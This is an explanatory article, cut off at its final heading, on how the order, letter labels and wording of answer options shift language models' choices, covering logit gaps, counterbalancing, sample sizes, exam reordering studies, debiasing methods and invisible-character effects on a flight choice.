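# How the position and wording of answer options change what language models choose

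## How a language model chooses between two options

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character) based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Many people use such models to choose from a short list: the right answer to an exam question, the better of two essays, the flight a customer would book, the pedestrians a runaway car should spare. The choice depends on what the options are, but it can also depend on how they are presented. Some models tend to choose the option that comes first (a position effect) or the one labelled "A" (a label effect). Some change their answer when a tester rephrases the question without changing its meaning (a wording effect). The term "form effect" covers all of these.

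The effects of position and wording are probably harder to notice on moral questions than on exams, where they lower the score. Moral questions have no answer key, so these effects can be mistaken for the model's opinions. A moral-choice test gives a model a series of dilemmas and records which side it takes in each. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) used 18 dilemmas, and its rules for writing them give a fair idea of what such a test needs. No law, safety rule or contract may settle the dilemma. The character must have the authority to decide, since otherwise a model can reply that the decision belongs to someone else. The two options should match in length and framing. The model then answers with a single letter.

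There are reasons to require a letter as the answer, even to a moral question. A model asked an open question may well write an essay on both sides, and someone then has to judge which side it took. A prose reply also comes without a probability, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out about automated decisions in general in *AnyJev Technical Report*. A forced choice gives a one-token answer in the same format for every model, often with a probability. However, the model has to answer even when almost nothing separates the options, and the resulting "A" looks the same as an "A" from a firm choice.

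### From prompt to answer

*Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail. The car can continue straight into two elderly pedestrians or swerve into a mother with two children. Suppose the prompt lists continuing straight as Case 1 and swerving as Case 2, and asks which the car should do.

The model turns this text into tokens and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become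 probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

On its own, the model might begin its reply to the car dilemma with "This", "I" or "As". To make the next token the choice itself, Kwon and colleagues write the first word of the reply, "Case", for the model. Almost the only sensible continuation is then "1" or "2". These option tokens, which name the model's choice, together received about 98% of the probability across the 32 models in the study. Kwon and colleagues discard the other tokens and apply softmax to the two remaining logits. Jurafsky and Martin describe a similar method, in which the prompt lists options that each begin with a letter in brackets, then ends on an open bracket.

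This readout can mislead because softmax over two tokens always returns two probabilities that add up to one, even if the model was about to write something else. Zhang and colleagues therefore check how much of the full probability falls on the option tokens before they trust any answer. For one model, gpt-oss, the share was 0.000 because the prompt ended just before a formatting marker that the model had to produce first, yet the answers still looked plausible. A smaller problem is that one digit can correspond to several tokens, for instance with and without a leading space. Bianco and Shiller (2026) pool these variants before comparing the digits in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, a study of choices between numbered options in a game that mentions pain and pleasure.

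### Only the gap matters

Write l₁ and l₂ for the logits of "1" and "2". The probability of "1", once the other tokens are out of the way, is

p₁ = exp(l₁) / (exp(l₁) + exp(l₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(l₁ − l₂))).

The second form depends only on the difference l₁ − l₂, called the logit gap, so logits of 20 and 19.9 give the same probabilities as logits of −3 and −3.1. The logits of other words in the vocabulary don't affect the result either. In the toy example, the logit of "all" is 0.3 higher than that of "the", so "all" gets 57% of the probability between those two words, whatever the logits of "your" and "that" are. The logit gap is also the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p₁/p₂.

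Before softmax, the program divides every logit by the temperature, T, so the gap between the two options becomes (l₁ − l₂)/T. It then samples a token according to the resulting probabilities. Lowering the temperature widens the gap and makes the higher-scoring option more likely. At temperature zero, division is impossible, so the program always takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

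| Logit gap | Likelier option, T = 1 | Likelier option, T = 0.5 | Likelier option, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | tie |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 55.0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 73.1% | 100% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 100% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 99.8% | 100% |

A tester who runs each dilemma once at temperature zero records the same answer whether the gap between the two options' scores is 0.1 or 3. However, a shift of 0.2 toward the other option would reverse the answer only where the gap is 0.1. A near-tie is a choice whose gap is small enough for an irrelevant change to reverse the likelier answer. No fixed number marks the boundary, since it depends on how much irrelevant changes shift that model's scores on that question.

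Log-odds are the natural scale for measuring how much an option's position or wording shifts a model's choice. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2026) studies how far a prompt's wording decides simulated purchases and scores each answer by the log-odds of "A" over "B". He notes that contributions add on this scale, whereas probabilities bunch up near zero and one. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 50% probability to 73%, but a 95% probability only to 98%.

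Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. They still calculate the answer token's probabilities from the logits in the same way, but those logits also depend on the reasoning text. Because the model samples that text, the gap between the two options' logits can differ from one run to the next. Studies that read logits directly usually avoid this by having the model answer immediately.

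### Adding a pull towards the first slot

Call the option of carrying straight on X. In the prompt above X was Case 1, but the tester could equally well have listed it as Case 2. Let d be the model's preference for X over the alternative, in logits, and let b be the pull of the first slot, whatever stands in it. The simplest assumption is that the two add:

- with X first, the log-odds of choosing X are (d + b)/T;
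- with X second, they are (d − b)/T.

A negative b means a pull towards the second slot. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this statistical model to language models that judge pairs of texts, and traces it to a 1977 statistics paper by Davidson and Beaver on order effects in paired comparisons. In *DIAL*, d is the difference between two quality scores, and each judge has its own b.

"Slot" can mean an option's position or its label. If Case 1 always comes first, b combines the effect of coming first with the effect of the label "1". Separating the two effects requires prompts in which the second option is labeled "1", and most tests don't include any.

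Here are three imaginary models at T = 1, with their behaviour at temperature zero in the last column.

| d | b | X chosen when first | X chosen when second | Mean | At temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% | X in both orders |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 83% | 20% | 51.5% | the first slot in both orders |
| 3 | 1.5 | 99% | 82% | 90% | X in both orders |

The top two rows have nearly the same mean, but the models behave differently. The model with no slot pull chooses almost at random, with a slight preference for X. The model with the same small preference and b = 1.5 mostly picks whichever option comes first. At temperature zero, only the sign of the log-odds matters, so the model with no slot pull always picks X. With d = 0.1 and b = 1.5, the log-odds of X are +1.6 when X comes first and −1.4 when it comes second, so the model always picks the first option. The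 model with d = 3 has the same slot pull, but its preference is larger than the pull, so it picks X in both orders. In general, the greedy answer follows the content when d is larger than b in size, and the slot when b is larger.

A pull of 1.5 is plausible. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which re-examines tests where models choose between two texts, reports how often each model chose the first one. Across 27 runs, the rate ranged from 0.109, for GPT-3.5 judging film summaries, to 0.923, for Llama 3.1 70B judging product descriptions. If the texts were evenly matched, those rates would correspond to b values of about −2.1 and 2.5.

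### Averaging over both orders

The usual precaution is counterbalancing, which means presenting each answer equally often in each position and under each label. In a two-option test, the tester presents X as "A" in half the trials and as "B" in the other half. The result depends on what the tester then averages.

Averaging the log-odds from the two orders removes the slot effect exactly, as long as the two-term model holds, because [(d + b) + (d − b)]/2 = d. For the slot-following model in the table, the average is (1.6 − 1.4)/2 = 0.1, which is its original preference. At another temperature the average is d/T, and multiplying by T recovers d. Zhang and colleagues prove the same result for any number of options. If every option takes every position once, the position effects add up to the same total for each option, and adding the same amount to every option's score doesn't change the softmax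 probabilities.

Averaging probabilities across the two orders understates the true preference, because the mean falls on the correct side of 50% but too close to it. The slot-following model's mean of 51.5% corresponds to log-odds of 0.06, a little over half the true preference. For the model with d = 3, the mean is 90%, or log-odds of 2.2, whereas a preference of 3 without any slot pull would give 95%. When d is small, the mean's log-odds are roughly the true preference multiplied by 4q(1 − q), where q is the chance of taking the first slot between two equal options. This factor is 0.6 when b = 1.5 and 0.18 when b = 3. Cai and colleagues show formally that, because the shrinkage is uneven, order-averaged probabilities generally can't be traced back to a single score for each item. They estimate the order effect as a separate term and use the remaining scores.

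At temperature zero even the direction disappears. A model that always takes the first slot chooses X in exactly half of a counterbalanced test, whether d is 0.1 or 1.4. Something very like this happens in practice. On one dilemma Won and colleagues drew 20 answers in each order from Claude Opus 4.8, which they reached through Anthropic's subscription command-line client. It answered "B" all 40 times. The letter never moved, the content behind it did, and the average was 0.50. Claude Fable 5, on the same dilemma, changed its letter when the labels swapped and chose the same side 93% of the time. (Averages over many dilemmas can land on 50% in a further way, when firm choices in opposite directions cancel.)

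Averaging log-odds would not help with the Opus result as it stands, because all twenty answers were the same. That makes the estimated probability 1 and the log-odds infinite. Cai and colleagues warn that data like these give no finite estimate. The tester needs the logits, or enough samples for the rarer answer to appear.

### How many samples a weak preference needs

Suppose there is no slot pull at all and the tester only wants to know whether the model prefers X. With d = 0.1 the true rate is 52.5%. The standard calculation, which NIST's *Sample sizes required* derives from the normal approximation to the binomial distribution, gives the number of independent answers needed to tell a rate p from 50%:

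n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of finding a preference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, the defaults in Stata's *power oneproportion*. For p = 0.525, the numerator is about 1.96 and the denominator is 0.000625, so n is about 3,100. Detecting a gap of 0.5 takes about 130 answers, and detecting a gap of 1 takes about 35.

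Researchers don't ordinarily ask a model about each dilemma 3,100 times. Won and colleagues asked about each one 40 times, more often than in a single-answer survey. With 40 answers, a 52.5% preference for X means 21 answers for X and 19 against. They estimate the margin of error around an even split at about 16 percentage points either way, so 40 answers are too few to distinguish this weak preference from chance.

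Reading the logits avoids the problem, since one pass through the model gives the gap without sampling error. This requires a model with public weights or a service that returns the model's probabilities. Mohammadi notes that closed models often return no probabilities, or only those of the few most likely tokens, which may not include both options.

Sampling more answers with the options in the same order doesn't reveal the effect of position. Three thousand answers from the slot-following model, all with X first, would give a precise estimate that it chooses X 83% of the time in that order, but they wouldn't show whether the cause was X itself or its position. About twenty answers in each order would have been enough to show that position was affecting the choice.

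### Random answers and arbitrary answers

When a model is nearly tied between two options, its answer can be random or arbitrary, though people tend to call both "random". An answer is random if it varies between samples of the same prompt. It is arbitrary if it stays the same across samples but is determined by the options' form, such as their order, labels or wording. At T = 1, the answer of the model with d = 0.1 and no slot pull is random. At T = 0, the answer of the model with d = 0.1 and b = 1.5 is purely arbitrary, and repeating the prompt will always give the same result.

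This is why asking the same question again can't show whether form decides the answer. Mohammadi explains that the distribution over answers is a fixed function of the text, so repeating the text only draws again from the same distribution. The tester has to change the form instead. The natural measure is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the chosen content changes when only the form does.

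*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports tests of Jev, a hosted service that returns a probability for each option instead of text. When 493 paired questions were repeated exactly, the option Jev favored changed 1.4% of the time. Reversing the order of the pair changed it in 8.8% of cases in one study and 8.5% in another. Testing only with exact repeats would therefore have understated the instability by a factor of about six.

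In theory, a temperature of zero makes the answer deterministic, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* observes that the output of commercial services still varies at that setting. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the batch size and the number and version of the processors can change the output. The variation comes from rounding errors, which are most likely to change the model's choice when the two options have nearly equal probabilities.

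### Where the two-term model breaks down

The model uses a single value of b for each language model, but it still gets a good deal right. It predicts that the slot matters most where the preference is weak, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias shows up in behaviour mainly when a menu's two options are close in utility. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) measured how certain decision models like Jev were about each option shown alone, then shuffled the options. Shuffling changed more than a third of the answers when certainty was below 0.8, and about 17% when it was between 0.9 and 0.999.

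It still changed 7% at 0.999 and above, which is harder to explain with a modest constant b. A certainty of 0.999 corresponds to a gap of about 7 in a two-way choice. The comparison is rough because many of these questions had more than two options, and a model may rate an option differently on its own than in a list. Still, either the pull is sometimes very large or the effects of preference and slot do not simply add.

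Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether preference and position add. On two tasks with 20 options each, they averaged log-probabilities over all 20 rotations of the list. If the two effects added exactly, reversing the list afterwards would change nothing. Across eleven models, averaging lowered the flip rate from 33% to 14% on one task and from 33% to 18% on the other, but not to zero. One possible cause they consider is that rotation leaves most options with the same neighbours, and how the model processes each option depends on the others. On a task with two options, the flip rate dropped from 18% to zero, but this does not show that the effects add, because the average already contains both orders and swapping them cannot change it.

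The pull also varies from question to question. In one of the two studies in *JEV versus LLMs*, the system leaned towards the second option by about 3.6 percentage points, although its maker reports a lean towards the first. In the other study, the average lean was close to zero, though the flip rate was nearly the same. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, one run of GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time, and another run on the same film comparison, on the same day, chose it 49% of the time. So a tester can't measure b once on convenient questions and subtract it from the results for others. The tester needs to present each dilemma in both orders and keep the two results separate.

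## Exam questions with the answers reordered

Exam questions have an answer key, so a tester can tell whether reordering the options made a model's answer worse without having to make a value judgment. Much of the early evidence on how a question's form affects models' answers comes from such exams. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) gave GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT questions from five benchmarks. Each question had three to five lettered options. They used the answer key to look for the order that led the model to the right answer and the order that led it to a wrong one.

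| Benchmark | GPT-4: usual order | Worst to best | InstructGPT: usual order | Worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions (CSQA) | 84.3% | 71.7–94.6% | 72.3% | 48.3–91.4% |
| Logical deduction | 92.3% | 84.2–97.3% | 64.0% | 24.6–98.7% |
| Abstract algebra | 57.0% | 27.0–80.0% | 33.0% | 2.0–72.0% |
| High school chemistry | 71.9% | 48.3–90.1% | 44.8% | 16.3–82.8% |
| Professional law | 66.1% | 53.4–78.2% | 48.6% | 23.7–74.3% |

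The worst order differs from question to question, so no ordinary exam would produce these extremes. The gap between the worst and best scores is the share of questions the model gets right in one order and wrong in another. For GPT-4 on algebra, that share is 53%. A model that always answered "A" would have a worst score of 0% and a best score of 100%. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped only slightly.

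Pezeshkpour and Hruschka proposed that these swings occur when a model is unsure which of its top two or three options is right and a positional bias, which can differ between questions, tips the choice. The evidence for uncertainty is indirect, because neither model's output included its confidence. Order mattered more on the benchmarks where the models made more errors. Reordering also changed InstructGPT's answers on more than 60% of the questions where it changed GPT-4's, and many of these questions had two nearly synonymous options, such as "overpriced" and "expensive" for items in shops. When asked whether more than one option could well be right, the models answered yes for over 94% of the unstable questions, but this is weak evidence on its own, since they might also say yes for questions they answer consistently.

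To test for an effect of position, the researchers had each model rank the options, then deleted all but the top two or three. Accuracy hardly changed (for GPT-4 on CSQA, it was 84.3% with five options and 84.2% with two). This suggests that the models choose mainly among their top few options, but it doesn't show that position decides which one they choose. A further test gives stronger evidence that position matters. With five options, GPT-4 was most likely to choose its favourite when it was at A and the runner-up was at E. Moving just those two options between the ends of the list reproduced 63% of the swing in accuracy on CSQA. Fixing them side by side in the first two places and reordering the rest left only 23% of it.

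### The letter or the place

Exams usually print A first and D last, so a model that picks "A" too often may be biased toward the letter or toward the first position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, using 20 models and three benchmarks. They first put the correct answer in the same position in every question of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Llama 30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5's score ranged from 60.9% when the correct answer was always D to 74.2% when it was always C.

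Zheng and colleagues measured bias as the standard deviation of the model's recall across letters, where the recall for a letter is the model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer carries that letter. The measure is zero if the model does equally well on all letters. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU it was 5.5 percentage points. They then shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter appeared in every place, so a preference for a place could not be mistaken for a preference for a letter. The bias fell only slightly, to 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, it fell to 1.0. They concluded that the main cause was a label effect, in which the model gives some letters extra probability regardless of what the options say.

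The remaining position effect was marginal in GPT-3.5 but pronounced in Llama 30B. In two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the imbalance on two benchmarks, possibly because the letter and position biases had partly cancelled each other out. Removing the letters also changes the task. The open models no longer named an option; instead, Zheng and colleagues compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each option. Some of the drop in bias may therefore come from the new way of reading the answer. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, cite an accuracy loss of 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CSQA from removing the letters.

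Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, kept letters on the options but varied the letters and the order separately. If a question had X printed first as A and Y second as B, they could swap the letters and leave the texts in place (B: X, then A: Y), move each text together with its letter (B: Y, then A: X), or swap the texts under fixed letters (A: Y, then B: X). The table gives flip rates from their results, in percent. Winogrande is a benchmark with two options per question.

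| Model and benchmark | Letters swap, texts stay | Texts move with their letters | Texts swap, letters stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, MMLU | 15.9 | 25.6 | 32.1 |
| Gemini Pro, MMLU | 19.0 | 32.1 | 36.3 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 24.2 | 31.0 | 28.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, Winogrande | 4.3 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 2 13B, Winogrande | 88.7 | 3.8 | 99.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, Winogrande | 96.3 | 20.1 | 100.0 |

For PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, the order of the options mattered more than their letters in 17 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark, which seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues. The Llama rows show why we shouldn't expect one answer for all models. All three Llama models changed the text they chose almost every time the texts were swapped, so none of them was choosing by content. But the 7B model chose by position, keeping the same text when only the letters changed, while the 13B model chose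 by letter, wherever that letter appeared. These two models look the same in the last column, which shows the only arrangement used in the usual counterbalanced test.

The two studies probably disagree about GPT-3.5 because they measured different things. Zheng and colleagues measured steady preference for certain letters over a whole exam, while Wei and colleagues counted individual answers that changed with the order. If a model favours the first place on some questions and the last on others, many answers can change while the recalls for the letters stay even. The studies also used different versions of GPT-3.5, and in both of the separating conditions Wei and colleagues printed the letters in reverse order down the page, an odd layout that may itself disturb a model. GPT-3.5 could well have had both a steady preference for certain letters and a larger, less regular sensitivity to order.

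### How PriDe removes the preference for a letter

Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them fairly, but the spread of recalls rose from 5.5 to 6.1. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the spread only to 4.5. Their own remedy, PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation), adjusts the probabilities instead of the prompt. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's prior for that letter multiplied by the probability the model assigns to the answer text itself. On the log scale, this is the additive model of preference and slot pull, extended to more than two options.

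Suppose a model has three options to choose from, X, Y and Z. The tester rotates them so that each text appears once under each letter, and reads off these probabilities:

| Texts at A, B, C | Probability of "A" | Probability of "B" | Probability of "C" |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Y, Z, X | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Z, X, Y | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

PriDe averages the logarithms in each column and applies softmax to the three averages. Each text is paired with each letter once, so the texts add the same amount to every column, and softmax cancels that amount. The result is the prior, here about 0.50 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.20 for C.

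The tester repeats this for a small sample of questions, say 5% of the exam, and averages the priors. Each remaining question needs to be asked in only one order. If the model gives the options probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, the tester divides them by the average priors to get 1.00, 1.17 and 0.75, then rescales these to 0.34, 0.40 and 0.26. This changes the answer from A to B. If the model had given A a probability of 0.90, and the others 0.07 and 0.03, A would have remained the answer, with 0.82. With four options and a 5% sample, this method takes 1.15 times as many model calls as asking every question once, while a full rotation takes four times as many.

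PriDe mostly changed answers that the model had given with low confidence, and the new answer was usually one of the model's original top two. It corrected more mistakes than it introduced. Zheng and colleagues also found that a prior estimated in one subject area worked reasonably well in another, with some loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different.

That result is hard to reconcile with the variation in slot pull between questions described earlier, because PriDe can only remove the part of the pull that most questions share. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that its prior also mixes label and position effects, since the letters always stay in alphabetical order. This doesn't harm the correction, but it means the estimate can't show whether the label or the position is responsible.

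### How the network picks a letter

These models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. Each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that every layer updates. Components called attention heads carry information to a token from the tokens before it. By the last token of an exam prompt, the network must have computed which answer is correct and which letter labels it.

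In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) isolated the second step with very easy questions. One prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four lettered colours. All their models could reply "yellow" when there were no letters, so a wrong letter meant the model had failed to match the text to its letter. To find where the matching happens, they ran the same question with "yellow" at A and again at B, then copied the last token's hidden state from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the state from layer 24 was enough to change the answer from A to B. Later layers, mainly 26 and 29, raised the logit of the letter already selected.

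Wiegreffe and colleagues also replaced A, B, C and D with Q, Z, R and X. Olmo and a small Qwen model at first gave high logits to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right letters only in late layers. The models therefore have a tendency to favour certain answer letters regardless of the question. This tendency could produce a label effect, although the models eventually answered these questions correctly. Wiegreffe and colleagues also cite work on GPT-2, an early model, in which changing a single internal vector greatly reduced a bias towards "A".

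*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, selects the letter of the correct answer. Certain attention heads attend from the final token to the option letters and promote the correct one. They appear to use both the option's place in the list and its letter. If so, position and label effects can both enter at this step. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes other heads, called "decision heads", that attend mainly to the content of the options and pass on which one to choose.

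Position can also matter before the model selects a letter, because these models use causal attention, which lets each token draw only on tokens before it. The network can therefore use the first option when processing the second, but not the reverse. A separate mechanism, position encoding, represents how far apart tokens are. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute position bias to these two components.

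According to the mathematical analysis in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), causal attention favours early tokens, more strongly in deeper layers, whereas common position encodings weaken the influence of distant tokens and so favour recent ones. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) adds that models give disproportionate attention to the very first tokens of a text, whatever they mean. The theory therefore gives reason to expect that models will favour some positions, but does not establish which ones. On four-option questions, *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Llama models chose the first option most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last.

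### Does a wide gap protect an answer?

If form effects mostly decide near-ties, reordering should not change answers with a wide logit gap. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, tested something close to this on Laya, a small decision model that scores each option directly instead of writing a letter. They asked 951 questions in several orders and counted a question as unstable if any order changed the answer. Overall, 25.8% were unstable. The share was 54% in the third of questions where Laya reported the least confidence, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the top third. It was still 2.6% in the most confident fifth. Accuracy averaged 42% on the unstable questions and 79% on the stable ones. Wei and colleagues also found that answers changed more often in exam subjects where PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 scored lower.

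A wide gap therefore helps only if it comes from the content. A model with a content preference of 0.1 and a slot pull of 3 gives whichever option comes first a probability of about 95%, so its confidence comes almost entirely from the slot. Averaging the top probability over several orders doesn't expose the problem, because that probability is high in every order.

Models that judge which of two texts is better are also more affected by order when the texts are close in quality. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured position bias in model judges on 22 tasks, and the published version reports that the bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers and little on the length of the texts. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs produced inconsistent verdicts in 25% of cases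 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B. Order seems to affect judgments of taste more than judgments of fact, since the reasoning models in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) resisted reordering better on factual data than on data about human preferences. Here too, a model can answer a repeated prompt consistently and still be biased by position. Among the judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement with itself on repeated prompts, 0.992, and was also one of the most position-biased.

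### Newer models and longer reasoning

Khan and L also ran gemma4-31b, a recent general-purpose language model, through every rotation of three of their question sets. The flip rate was 0.9% on the sentiment of short texts, 2.4% on types of hardware failure and 0% on support tickets. These rates are far lower than the 2023 figures, but the questions were easy. A Qwen model wrote them, and Khan and L discarded every item on which a second, blind call to Qwen gave a different label. That filter removes many of the questions on which two options are nearly tied. Gemma answered between 96.6% and 99.4% of the questions correctly, so there were few on which it was undecided enough for reordering to change its answer.

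On harder exam questions, the effect has shrunk but not disappeared. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the correct MMLU answer at A, B, C and D in turn and compared accuracy. When the models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut DeepSeek-V4's gap to 1.5 points but left GPT-5.2's unchanged. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning. Li and colleagues call "thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, nearly immune to position bias. For multiple-choice questions, the evidence comes from two DeepSeek models, and because the measure compares average accuracies, opposite shifts on different questions can cancel out.

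*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) looks at individual questions and reaches a nearly opposite conclusion. Across thirteen combinations of model and reasoning mode, it reports that position bias on a question grows with the length of the reasoning. According to a summary on NeuronFeed, the full DeepSeek-R1 looked almost unbiased overall, with a score of 0.019 on the paper's bias measure, but it scored 0.071 on the quarter of questions with the longest reasoning.

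Long reasoning may be a sign of a difficult choice, where position would matter anyway, rather than the cause of the bias. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models form a first guess on reading a question and reflect for longer when their later reasoning conflicts with it. One experiment in *More Thinking, More Bias* counts against this as the full explanation. According to NeuronFeed, when a small model trained on R1's output continued from later and later points in its reasoning, the share of continuations that moved to the option favoured by position rose from 16% to 32%.

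Some small models become more biased towards a position when asked to reason. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* estimated that step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's position effect from 0.17 to 2.63 and changed Qwen 3 8B's from 0.31 to −1.14, reversing its direction. The models' choices also became more deterministic in general, so a larger position effect doesn't necessarily mean that more answers changed. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning usually helps current large models on exams, but they don't show that it helps on the few questions where a model is still nearly undecided after long deliberation.

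### Changing the training or the network

Shuffling the answer options during training is meant to stop a model from learning to favour one position. Khan and L trained Laya further on 2,818 examples, with and without shuffling. The flip rate fell from 25.8% to 11.4% without shuffling and to 7.2% with it, so most of the improvement came from the extra examples. When they repeated the training with other random seeds, the flip rates with and without shuffling overlapped.

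Another test used lists in which every option had the same description. With twelve such options, the original Laya gave the most likely position 4.9 times the probability of the least likely. After shuffled training the ratio was still 2.2, higher than the 1.4 after training without shuffling. Shuffled training had taught the model to use the descriptions when they differed, but position still affected its choices when they were identical.

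Changing how the network processes the list works better. In tree attention, each option can draw on the question and on its own earlier words, but not on the other options, and all the options start from the same position number. The network therefore has no information about which option came first. A version of this layout cut Laya's flip rate to 0.5% and barely changed its accuracy. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, compared eight remedies on one small model and also favoured tree attention. It removed order effects entirely. Average accuracy did not fall when they trained the model with tree attention, but it fell by 1.1 points when they added it after training. PriDe and shuffled training had little effect. The training data already placed the correct answers evenly across positions, so the model may have had little constant position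 preference to remove.

Liu and colleagues also tested ten existing decision models on worst-case accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every order tried. All ten scored lower on this measure than on average, and on hard knowledge questions the drop was 13.5% to 64.2% of their average accuracy. OpenAI's Decisions API lost 2.2% on a task with 4 options and 55.8% on the same task with 151. The second figure is partly due to the method, because the number of orders tried rises with the number of options.

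A network that can't detect order can still favour some labels. In the test with identical descriptions, Laya still favoured some option names after Khan and L had removed its ability to detect position. Most people who test commercial models can change only the prompt, not the network. With two options and two letters, there are four possible prompts, because either text can come first and either letter can label it. Running all four separates the effect of position from the effect of the letter, but takes twice as many runs as the usual swap.

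## A choice between two flights and the effect of invisible characters

Unlike an exam question, a choice between a cheap flight and a fast one has no single right answer, because it depends on how much the traveller values money and time. Mohammadi asked language models which of two flights from Chicago to Atlanta they preferred, and told them to answer with a single letter, A or B. Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, while Flight B costs $350 and takes two. The faster flight saves three hours for $150, so the choice should be close for anyone who values an hour at around $50.

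The study used four models with public weights: Qwen 3.8 27B, Meta's Muse Glimmer and two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. Mohammadi switched off their reasoning, or set it to the lowest level, so that the first token was the answer. He then inserted blank lines or zero-width spaces after the question without changing any of the words. Software uses zero-width spaces to mark where a line may break. Readers can't see them, but the model processes them as part of the text.

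He read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly from the models, so sampling did not affect the results. The log-odds in this table are calculated from his probabilities. For example, ln(0.438/0.562) is −0.25.

| Model and prompt | Probability of the cheaper flight | Log-odds | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer, original | 0.438 | −0.25 | B |
| with four zero-width spaces | 0.531 | +0.125 | A |
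| with five zero-width spaces | 0.500 | 0 | tie |
| Gemma 4 12B, original | 0.915 | +2.375 | A |
| with five blank lines | 0.593 | +0.375 | A |

Four invisible characters shifted Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 0.375, which reversed its answer because it started only 0.25 below an even split. The same shift would take Gemma 4 12B from a probability of 0.915 to 0.940. The blank lines shifted Gemma's log-odds by 2, more than five times as far, but the cheaper flight remained its more likely answer. At temperature zero, a tester would therefore record a reversal for Muse Glimmer and no change for Gemma, even though Gemma's preference moved more.

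Mohammadi chose these two cases because the answers moved, so they don't show the size of a typical effect, but similar effects appeared in other tests. Gemma 4 12B's probability ranged from 0.469 to 0.967 as he added up to 200 blank lines, and at some counts it switched to the faster flight. A real questionnaire wouldn't contain 200 blank lines, but he also tried 1, 5, 20 and 100 extra line breaks on sixteen versions of the flight question. For Muse Glimmer and both Gemma models, the log-odds on every version changed with at least one of these counts.

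As with the order of the options, repeating the original question would not have revealed any of this, because at temperature zero Muse Glimmer would answer "B" every time and look consistent.

### A stable probability can hide a large shift

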